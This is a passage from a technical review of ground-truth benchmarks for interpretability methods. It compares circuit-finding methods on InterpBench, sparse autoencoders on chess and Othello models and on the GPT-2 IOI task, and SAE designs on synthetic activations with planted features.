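Gupta and colleagues also compared the networks' accuracy after removing the components that ACDC rejects, and the results support the same conclusion. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracy of the SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled ones. Networks trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to ordinary networks on both measures, at 0.12 on the previous one and 0.86 on this one. The strictness loss may therefore make networks slightly less realistic, although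 Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm claim.

The ordinary networks in these comparisons were small transformers trained on the same simple tasks. The results show that SIIT weights resemble those of such networks, but not that they resemble those of a language model. Tan and colleagues note, for instance, that the SIIT networks use Tracr's architecture and so lack the normalisation layers found in typical transformers.

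### Results for circuit-finding methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods. Each method has to decide which connections between components belong to the circuit:

- ACDC, already familiar from the tests on compiled models, works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose effect falls below a chosen threshold.
- Node subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. It aims to preserve the network's output while paying a penalty for each component it retains.
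- Edge subnetwork probing does the same for individual connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, without disrupting any of them separately.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients over several steps between the original and the altered activations, which makes the estimate more accurate when the network responds non-linearly.

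The score is AUROC, with the connections of the true circuit as the positive cases. For each other method, the table below gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from that method, where 0.5 means no difference, followed by the p-value for the difference. The last column gives the median AUROC from a rerun by Tan and colleagues on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench.

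| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher (Gupta and colleagues) | p-value (Gupta and colleagues) | Median AUROC (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | 0.960 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.855 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 | 0.848 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that ACDC was significantly better than both forms of subnetwork probing and statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Its lead over node subnetwork probing is large, and informative because an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had rated the two about equal. Their evidence for a lead over edge subnetwork probing is much weaker. The effect size of 0.541 is below their threshold for even a small effect, and a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when it is one of ten pairwise comparisons. The rerun supports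 their conclusion more strongly, with a gap of 0.12 between the two medians. Finding no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC on 16 tasks does not prove that EAP-IG is as good.

Plain EAP did badly in the first study and well in the second. The two studies used partly different networks and settings, and the results also depend on how the curve is drawn. When Tan and colleagues compared circuits at ten fixed sizes instead of every possible threshold, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind two new methods they had introduced.

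The training procedure may also have influenced the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Subnetwork probing and EAP both rely on gradients, so they may do worse here than on ordinary networks. EAP-IG also uses gradients but did not seem to be affected. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. That inference is weaker if the method fails because of a peculiarity of SIIT training.

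A method can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors, because the true circuit contains only about 6% of the connections in a typical network. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one, ACDC's median precision was 0.71 and its median recall was 0.56, meaning it missed about 44% of the true connections in a typical case.

Circuits that better preserve a network's behaviour are not always more accurate, although it is commonly assumed that a circuit which preserves behaviour must be the right one. In the rerun, edge subnetwork probing preserved behaviour slightly better than EAP-IG (0.952 against 0.945) but had lower average precision for the true connections (0.51 against 0.62). This difference in precision could be measured only because the true circuits were known.

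### Known circuits are not known features

InterpBench lacks the ground truth needed to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its labels identify heads and feed-forward layers, while an SAE returns directions within an activation. For example, in the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the first feed-forward layer corresponds to the program's variable `is_x`. The interventions swap that layer's entire output, so they do not show which direction represents the variable, or whether a single direction does.

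They do not even establish that the layer has computed `is_x`. Suppose the layer only passed on the token's identity, and the attention head that reads it computed whether the token was "x". Swapping the layer's output would then have the same effect as swapping `is_x` in the program, and the network would pass. An SAE trained on that layer might correctly find one latent for each letter and none for "x or not".

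Researchers can still run a partial test. The program gives the value of every variable on every input, so they can check whether some latent rises and falls with `is_x`. A match would be encouraging, but a failure would be hard to interpret, for the reason just given. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a feature-finder should recover the variables' values, but they did not run the test because the networks have so few features.

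Gupta and colleagues propose training at a finer level, with subspaces in place of whole heads, so that the benchmark could evaluate SAEs and methods that search for the direction of a given variable. The loss allows this, since Geiger and colleagues define IIT for any chosen set of neurons, and the small network above already assigns one variable to each hidden unit. But the experimenter would then choose the geometry of the features. If the chosen directions were all at right angles, for instance, the test would not cover superposition. They also suggest giving each network many circuits, which would supply more features but would not determine where each one is represented.

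Two projects from 2026 use InterpBench with its original labels. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on some of the known circuits to predict others, and left finer divisions of the network to later research. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced CircuitLasso in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The method predicts the activations of later components from those of earlier ones and keeps only the strongest links. On InterpBench it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and much faster. They then applied it to SAE latents in language models, where they could judge the circuits only by whether a reader could make sense of them and whether the circuits helped with a practical task. The benchmark result is evidence that the method can link components, but not that the latents are the right units to link.

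Another limit is that the tasks are simple. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, attributes this to the need to design each circuit by hand. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data have the opposite gap, since every feature direction is known but no circuit uses them.

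## Board games and a grammatical task: trained models with labelled variables

InterpBench gets its known circuits by training a network towards them. Researchers can instead train a network in the ordinary way on a task whose rules determine what it should keep track of, such as a board game. The rules supply exact labels, which ordinary text lacks. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* points out that a search for the word "lead" finds both the metal and the verb. However, the network may not store the board position in the same terms as the labels.

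### Two networks that read game records

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested SAEs on two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The Othello network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess network from 16 million human games, written as text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Both received only the moves as input and were trained only to predict what comes next. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Earlier researchers had recovered the board from both networks with linear probes.

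Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on 512-dimensional activations taken after the sixth layer. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents. The labels are yes-or-no properties of the position. One set records which piece is on each square, with 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. Another set, for chess only, covers strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check or has a piece pinned in front of the king. Karvonen and colleagues chose these strategic properties from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero.

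### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures how well single latents match the properties. A latent counts as "on" when its value exceeds some fraction t of its highest value in the data. For each property, Karvonen and colleagues find the latent and threshold with the highest F1, then average over the properties:

coverage = average over properties g of [ highest F1(latent i at threshold t, property g) over all i and t ]

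Board reconstruction can use several latents to predict one property. It first uses 1,000 games to find latents for each property, keeping those for which the property holds at least 95% of the time the latent is on. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property holds whenever any of its latents is on. The score is the average F1 across the predicted boards, excluding empty squares.

Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ a lot. Suppose a white pawn stands on e4 in 200 of 1,000 positions, and four latents each respond to that pawn together with a different arrangement of other pieces. Each latent is on only in a different 50 of those 200 positions. It therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4, so the pawn contributes a score of only 0.4 to the coverage average. Together the four latents mark all 200 positions, so the reconstruction of that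 piece is perfect. A sparsity penalty encourages latents of this sort, and Karvonen and colleagues found many of them.

They also had to exclude chess pieces still on their starting squares, because early in a game most of the board can be guessed from how far into the text the network has read. An SAE trained after the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

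### How the SAEs scored

The table gives the best results for the contents of the squares. The untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but random weights.

| Game and measure | SAE on untrained network | SAE on trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
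| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The near-zero reconstruction scores for untrained networks show that the SAEs were detecting something the trained networks had learned. Coverage has a higher floor, since a latent that was always on would score 0.27 for any property that holds in about 16% of positions. A coverage of 0.52 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The chess figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the same work's breakdown by property gives 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

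Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. The gap could also come partly from the scoring, because a probe can weigh all 512 entries of the activation, while the reconstruction rule uses only whether certain latents are on or off. Karvonen and colleagues say that another rule might give qualitatively different results. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers SAEs to probes for studying an Othello network because they separate compositional features better, but this is a judgement about insight, not accuracy.

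For the strategic properties, the untrained network matters even more:

| Chess property (for the player to move) | Linear probe F1 | SAE coverage, trained network | SAE coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
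| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is almost worthless as evidence, because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on and even an untrained network carries information about the move number. The en passant score is much better evidence, because the untrained network gives almost no information about this special pawn capture, which is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. The perfect score for check may be less impressive than it seems, since chess notation usually puts a plus sign after a checking move.

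### Comparing SAE designs on the board

Karvonen and colleagues also used the board to compare ways of training SAEs. Their own method, p-annealing, starts with the usual L1 penalty, which sums the latent values, and then raises each value to a power p that falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. A latent with a value of 32 adds 32 to the sum at first but only 2 at the end. The final penalty is therefore closer to a count of active latents and shrinks large values less. SAEs trained this way performed about as well as gated SAEs. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide which latents are active and how large they are, and they need 50% more computation per pass.

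SAEs with 8,192 latents scored no better than those with 4,096 on the usual proxy measures, but they did better on coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues see this as a real improvement that the proxies missed. Part of it may be mechanical, since coverage takes the best match among all the latents and a larger dictionary has more to choose from. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) supports their wider point, finding on language models that gains on proxy measures do not reliably bring better practical performance.

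Results on board games vary a good deal with the network, the SAE and the scoring rule. An earlier report, cited in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello network. Cao and colleagues used the Othello network to look for illegal moves instead of board positions. They measured how far the activation moves from one turn to the next, compared this with the usual distance in legal games, and looked for a change between the four moves before a given point and the four from that point on. The method needs no labelled examples of illegal moves.

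The detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 on raw activations. It did better on latents from several of the eight SAE designs tested, and best on those from the gated SAE, at about 0.75. These SAEs therefore made a change in the network's state easier to detect, though the detector uses all the latents at once and doesn't test whether any single one has a meaning. Linear probes trained on labelled data also separated legal from illegal moves and told three kinds of rule violation apart.

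### A dictionary built from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used labelled variables to study a real language model, GPT-2 small. They chose the IOI task described earlier, in which the model must work out who receives the drink. Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed relies on the same information.

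Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a dictionary directly. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences in which Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. They obtained the directions for the other names and the two word orders in the same way. The reconstruction of an activation is then

x̂ = overall average + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

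with exactly three active features. Plain averages work because the three attributes vary independently in the data. When attributes are correlated, Makelov and colleagues recommend linear regression instead.

Researchers can use the same vectors to edit the model's activations. Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, u(recipient = Mary) is (2, 0), and u(recipient = Anna) is (0, 3). Subtracting the first vector and adding the second changes an activation of (3.2, 1.1) from a sentence about Mary to (1.2, 4.1). If the dictionary is right, the model should now answer "Anna".

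This dictionary shows what a sparse description of the activations can achieve, and *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* calls it a "skyline" for SAEs. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with it on three tests.

- **Approximation.** They replaced activations in the circuit with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still favoured the right name. They also did the reverse, keeping the overall average and the reconstruction error but removing everything else, to see whether the model lost the ability.
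- **Control.** They tried to change one attribute by removing a few latents and adding a few others. A search chose the latents that brought the activation closest to that of a sentence with the desired attribute. An edit succeeded if the model's next word was the same as when they inserted that sentence's real activation.
- **Interpretability.** They computed F1 for each latent against the attribute values and combinations of them, then checked whether the latents with clear labels were the ones that affected the answer.

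The control test does not require latents to match the three attributes one by one, but it needs a limit on the size of an edit, because replacing the entire activation would always succeed. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

### SAEs against the supervised dictionary

The supervised dictionary's reconstructions preserved the task, and its edits agreed with the real replacement more than 80% of the time. Edits to the repeated name were harder to judge, since the model's answer often agreed with the expected one even without an edit.

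The first SAE results, from May 2024, were much weaker. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task approximated the activations fairly well. They could change the word order and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed to alter more features than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both tests. They often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and these edits could replace nearly the whole reconstruction. They gave no better control than SAEs trained on the task with their directions fixed at random values. The interpretability results were more encouraging, as both kinds of SAE had many latents with clear labels. In the task SAEs, keeping only those latents often preserved much of the model's performance.

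Makelov and colleagues also described two failures. The first was in an attention head where both names affect the answer and removing either has about the same effect. But across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, the SAEs found latents for many recipients and few repeated names. Makelov and colleagues called this feature occlusion and suspected it happened because the recipient's directions were slightly longer. To test this, they subtracted part of the recipient's contribution from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents for repeated names appeared. This is good evidence for their explanation, and it shows how a larger variable can make an SAE overlook another that the network uses.

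The other failure, over-splitting, affected attributes with two values. SAEs tended to divide such an attribute among many latents with no clear meaning, when two latents would have been enough. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both failures in toy models, which suggests they are not specific to this task.

The poor control results improved within weeks. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024) acknowledges that the first study had not optimised its SAEs much. A wider search found that gated SAEs beat the original design throughout, and TopK SAEs beat gated ones in most cases. Sparsity predicted the quality of edits better than the model's performance on reconstructed activations did. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, concluded that TopK SAEs could almost match the supervised features. The revised conference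 version of the original study (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports that the original SAE design remains markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but that gated and especially TopK SAEs are competitive with the dictionary, even when an edit removes one latent and adds one.

The 2024 failure was therefore partly due to the particular SAEs and how the researchers chose them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a similar sensitivity in a larger model, where choosing latents with labelled data greatly improved steering. The later success also depended on narrow conditions. The competitive SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK version allowed three active latents per activation, matching the number of attributes. Someone exploring a model without knowing the task would not know to make either choice. The SAEs did best when the search could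 use the target activation to pick different latents for every edit. SAEs trained on web text, which are closer to what researchers use in practice, still did badly in the 2025 version, although they used the original SAE design.

### When the labels are not the network's own variables

All of these scores depend on labels that people chose, and those labels can mislead, as they did with Othello. Li and colleagues trained the Othello network and recovered the board from it with a non-linear probe. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

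The choice matters because a linear probe can add numbers but not multiply them. Let the turn be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let a disc be +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black exactly when the product is +1, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from these two numbers, even though they determine it completely.

An SAE would have the same problem. Suppose a latent is on exactly when a certain square holds one of the current player's discs. Its F1 is 1 against the label "mine" but only 0.5 against "black", because half of its firings are wrong and it misses half of the black discs, assuming each side is to move equally often.

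Karvonen and colleagues found that in chess too, interpretable latents usually represent pieces relative to the player to move ("mine") rather than by colour ("white"). They therefore used only activations from just before white's move, when the two mean the same thing. Other mismatches between latents and labels are harder to anticipate. One latent in a chess SAE responded to a knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it was. Karvonen and colleagues think it may represent an opposing knight one square from the opponent's back rank, which labels for individual squares would have split in two.

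Zhang (2026) used SAEs and transcoders (similar sparse networks that stand in for a feed-forward layer) to study a network that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board, and tried to explain each latent with a decision tree over hand-written properties. In the first layer, 58.1% of the transcoder's latents had a nearly perfect explanation, with an F1 above 0.99. The share was lower in deeper layers. The unexplained latents could be artefacts of the method, or they could follow variables that nobody had thought to write down.

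Comparing an SAE with a probe for the same label helps narrow down the cause of a low score. When both do poorly, as with forks in chess, the network may not represent the property linearly, or at all. When the probe succeeds and the SAE fails, as with the chance to give check, the information is present but no single latent isolates it. The SAE may still have captured the property by splitting it across several latents. In the IOI task, for example, an SAE could have one latent for "Mary is the recipient and comes first" and another for "Mary is the recipient and comes second". If the two orders were equally common, each latent would have an F1 of only 0.67 for "Mary is the recipient", though together they would cover it exactly.

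Makelov and colleagues object that board-state labels make sense to people but may not match the network's own computations. They first checked their own attributes by confirming that edits based on them changed the model's answers as expected, which is stronger support than a high probe score. But their objection is weaker for Othello, because earlier researchers had changed the network's next move by editing its internal representation of the board. Makelov and colleagues also concede that they imposed the attributes themselves. Their interpretability test is more flexible and accepts groups of up to ten names, or thirty for the SAEs trained on web text, but this makes a good match easier to find by chance.

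Labels can also fit the activations well but reveal little about how a network plays. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games, which could classify a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves and allow near-perfect decoding of the board while probably relying on memorised patterns. Karvonen and colleagues' Othello network was trained on random games and did not have this weakness, but their chess network was trained on games between people.

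## Synthetic activations with a planted dictionary

With board games, researchers know what is on every square but not which directions the network uses to store it. If they instead generate the activations themselves from planted directions, they know the whole dictionary and exactly when and how strongly each feature fires.

### Building an activation from known directions

To make one activation, a program decides which features fire, draws a strength for each of them, and adds up their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write the result as

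a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and b is a constant offset. The strength cᵢ is 0 if the feature doesn't fire. If it does fire,

cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's usual strength, σᵢ is how much the strength varies, and εᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

Take three features in two dimensions, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 1) and no offset. Suppose features 1 and 2 fire and feature 3 does not. If feature 1 has μ = 5 and σ = 0.5, a draw of 0.4 gives it a strength of 5.2. If feature 2 has μ = 4.5 and σ = 0.5, a draw of −1 gives it a strength of 4. The activation is then

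5.2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.6, 3.2)

The SAE receives only the pair (7.6, 3.2), while the experimenter keeps a record of which features fired. This activation also equals 7.6d₁ + 3.2d₃, so features 1 and 3 reconstruct it perfectly even though feature 3 is off. Nobody could tell from this activation alone which two features were active, so an SAE can find the right features only from patterns across many activations.

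### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and the program then adjusts them to reduce their overlap. The average feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature it overlaps most. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. Firing rates fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. On average, 34 features fire at once.

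Concepts in real text tend to occur together, so the benchmark also makes some features fire together. For each activation, the program draws one normally distributed number per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate (1.64 for a rate of 5%). The numbers are slightly correlated, so some pairs of features fire together more often than they would by chance, and others less often.

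Most features also belong to a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. The child's strength also scales with the parent's. If a parent with a usual strength of 5 fires at 6, a child that would have had a strength of 4 gets 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. These rules would make the lower features in a tree too rare, so the program raises their initial probabilities, which compensates only approximately.

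Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training one of these SAEs takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 graphics card.

### Scoring an SAE against the planted dictionary

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely an SAE's directions match the planted ones. Despite its name, it is an average of cosine similarities. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, ignoring signs. If wⱼ is the direction of latent j, and m is the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, then

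MCC = (1/m) × sum of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the matched pairs

Suppose an SAE trained on the three features above has two latents, w₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are:

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| w₂ | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both latents are closest to d₂, but only one can be matched to it. The best pairing is w₁ with d₁ and w₂ with d₂, which gives an MCC of (0.80 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.90. Pairing w₁ with d₂ and w₂ with d₃ would give only 0.88. Leaving d₃ unmatched doesn't lower the score, because the average covers only the matched pairs. An SAE with 4,096 latents could therefore miss three quarters of the features in SynthSAEBench and still have a perfect MCC. Random directions would score up to about 0.15, since almost any direction overlaps some planted feature by that much.

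The benchmark also treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature with the closest direction, computes its F1, and averages over the latents. MCC depends only on the decoder's directions, while F1 also depends on whether the encoder activates latents on the right inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses both as reference scores for auditing the measures that researchers apply to SAEs on real language models.

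### Better reconstruction, worse recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically, as they do on language models.

Logistic-regression probes, a standard kind of linear probe, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, and the SAEs missed information that was easily available. However, the probes had the advantage of learning from labels, and each had its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1, while a latent counted as on whenever its value was above zero. Better thresholds might close some of the gap. Changing L0 did not close it, as recall rose but precision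 fell when more latents were active.

Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored badly on both MCC and F1. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It selects the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left.

The three-feature example shows how this can go wrong even when the SAE has the correct dictionary. The inner products of (7.6, 3.2) with the three directions are 7.6, 7.12 and 3.2, so the procedure picks feature 1. Subtracting 7.6d₁ leaves (0, 3.2). The inner products are now 0, 2.56 and 3.2, so it picks feature 3. The reconstruction is then perfect, but the procedure has missed feature 2 and picked feature 3, which should be off.

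A simpler encoder that kept the two largest of the original inner products would correctly pick features 1 and 2. If it also used those inner products as strengths, its reconstruction would be (11.9, 5.7), which is far from the activation. Training can correct some of this error, but the example shows why a more flexible way of choosing latents can improve reconstruction while making the choice of features worse.

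To test whether overlap was responsible, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Reducing the dimensions increased the overlap, and Matching Pursuit SAEs then explained more variance even though their MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less variance. Researchers could not run this experiment on a language model, because they can't change how much its features overlap or check which ones were active.

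### Feature hedging

An SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and studied it in an SAE with a single latent. Their data contain two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when it fires. In one case, feature 1 fires alone on 30% of inputs, both fire on 10%, and neither fires on the rest.

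The correct latent points along d₁ and doesn't respond to feature 2. Its squared error is 0 when feature 1 fires alone and 1 when both fire, for an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If the encoder and decoder both use 0.96d₁ + 0.28d₂ instead, the error rises to 0.08 when feature 1 fires alone but falls to 0.46 when both fire. The average is then 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.07, so training favours the mixed latent over the correct one. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because feature 2 never fires without feature 1, so the mixed latent is on no more often than the correct one.

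Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not hierarchical. If two features tend not to fire together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. If they fire together more often than chance but can also fire separately, the component is positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong enough to prevent it. When the features were independent, the latent was correct. Adding a second latent also removed the hedging in both correlated cases.

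For a parent and child, however, a second latent replaces hedging with another fault, feature absorption, as in the earlier example of a latent for words that begin with "e" except "elephant". Absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents, and hedging comes from the reconstruction loss. Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider and hedging gets worse as they get narrower, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they are more prone to hedging because their first few latents behave like a very narrow SAE.

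Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the existing latents' directions moved along the new ones. If the old latents had contained parts of the features the new latents represent, the further training should remove those parts. As controls, they trained the original SAE on the same additional text and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

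SynthSAEBench has four times as many features as latents, so hedging is to be expected. An SAE could in principle still get perfect scores if each of its 4,096 latents tracked one feature correctly. But the usual training loss rewards mixing features, so an SAE that minimises it well may still score badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is the problem new designs should solve, because they believe SAEs on language models face it too.

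### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues removed this handicap by giving their SAEs 3,200 latents for 3,200 planted features and setting the target L0 to 20, the true average number of active features per sample. The planted features have random directions and fire independently. Each feature fires on 0.625% of samples in the even setting, while the rates range from 0.0003% to 6.3% in the uneven setting. A feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction.

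In the even setting, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The 7–9% recovery and 71% explained variance mentioned earlier come from the uneven setting, where TopK explained about as much variance but recovered 43% of the features. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

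TopK's success in the even setting shows that the activations contain enough information to find the directions and that an SAE of this size can represent them. The other designs must therefore have failed because of how they select latents or how training adjusts them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it activates exactly 20 latents per sample, which allows fewer alternative solutions. This count matches the data only approximately, since the number of active features per sample varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

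They nevertheless call TopK's success an artefact of the simple data, because on real activations TopK SAEs do only slightly better on standard scores than versions with frozen random parts. This is weak support, since they also argue that those scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK might be recovering more features on real activations too, without the scores reflecting it.

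The gap between reconstruction and recovery is consistent with older mathematical work on dictionary learning. Korznikov and colleagues note that finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and that without strong conditions several dictionaries can fit the same data. Their experiment confirms that this happens in practice with popular SAE designs.

### Why the two studies differ in severity

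The two studies differ in what they measure and in most of their settings. One reports an F1 of 0.88, which seems good but imperfect, and the other reports a recovery rate of 7–9%, which seems like a near-total failure.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Similarity to the most-overlapping feature (average) | 0.15 | about 0.36 |
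| SAE latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Features active at once (average) | 34 | 20 |
| Firing rates | 0.05% to 40% | 0.625% for all, or 0.0003% to 6.3% |
| Relations between features | correlations and trees | none |
| What the score averages over | latents | planted features |

Some of the difference comes from how the SAEs are scored. SynthSAEBench scores the quality of each latent, so features that no latent represents don't count against the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues count every planted feature equally, however rarely it fires. In their uneven setting, the rarest half of the features produce less than 1% of all firings, while the most common 8% produce about 55%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing most of the planted features. Weighting each feature by how often it fires would make the result look much less severe.

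Overlap is a more likely cause in the even setting, where rarity cannot explain the result because all features fire equally often. The overlap value of 0.36 in the table comes from a formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for random directions. Greater overlap means that a reading of any one feature contains more interference from the others. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is 0.10 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. If all active features have about the same strength, 20 of them in 100 dimensions add noise of roughly √20 × 0.10, or 45% of that strength. For 34 features in 768 dimensions, the noise is about 21%. The higher noise in 100 dimensions makes it much harder for an encoder to tell which features are on.

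Only Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs a latent for every feature, and this greater dictionary width should have had the opposite effect. Differences in overlap, training or the selection rule must have outweighed this advantage.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, but the results were inconclusive. For each planted feature, they found the highest similarity to any latent, then averaged these values across features. With 20 latents active, the average was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With 100 active, it was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others. TopK's lead doesn't contradict the original study, which didn't test plain TopK, but Matryoshka came last in this test after coming first in that study.

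The two groups probably used SAEs of different widths. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four features on average. A direction midway between four features at right angles has a similarity of 0.5 with each, so the average could not reach 0.83, even allowing for some overlap. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs must therefore have had many more latents. Extra width reduces hedging in most SAEs but does little for the first few latents of a Matryoshka SAE. This may explain part of the Matryoshka SAE's fall, but not why BatchTopK did almost as badly.

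### Is failure here decisive?

The lower-bound argument described earlier answers a common defence of SAEs, that they may do badly on a language model because the model's features aren't directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their results that the SAE designs and their training are at fault. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly, adding that the features in their synthetic data fire independently and that more realistic data would be harder.

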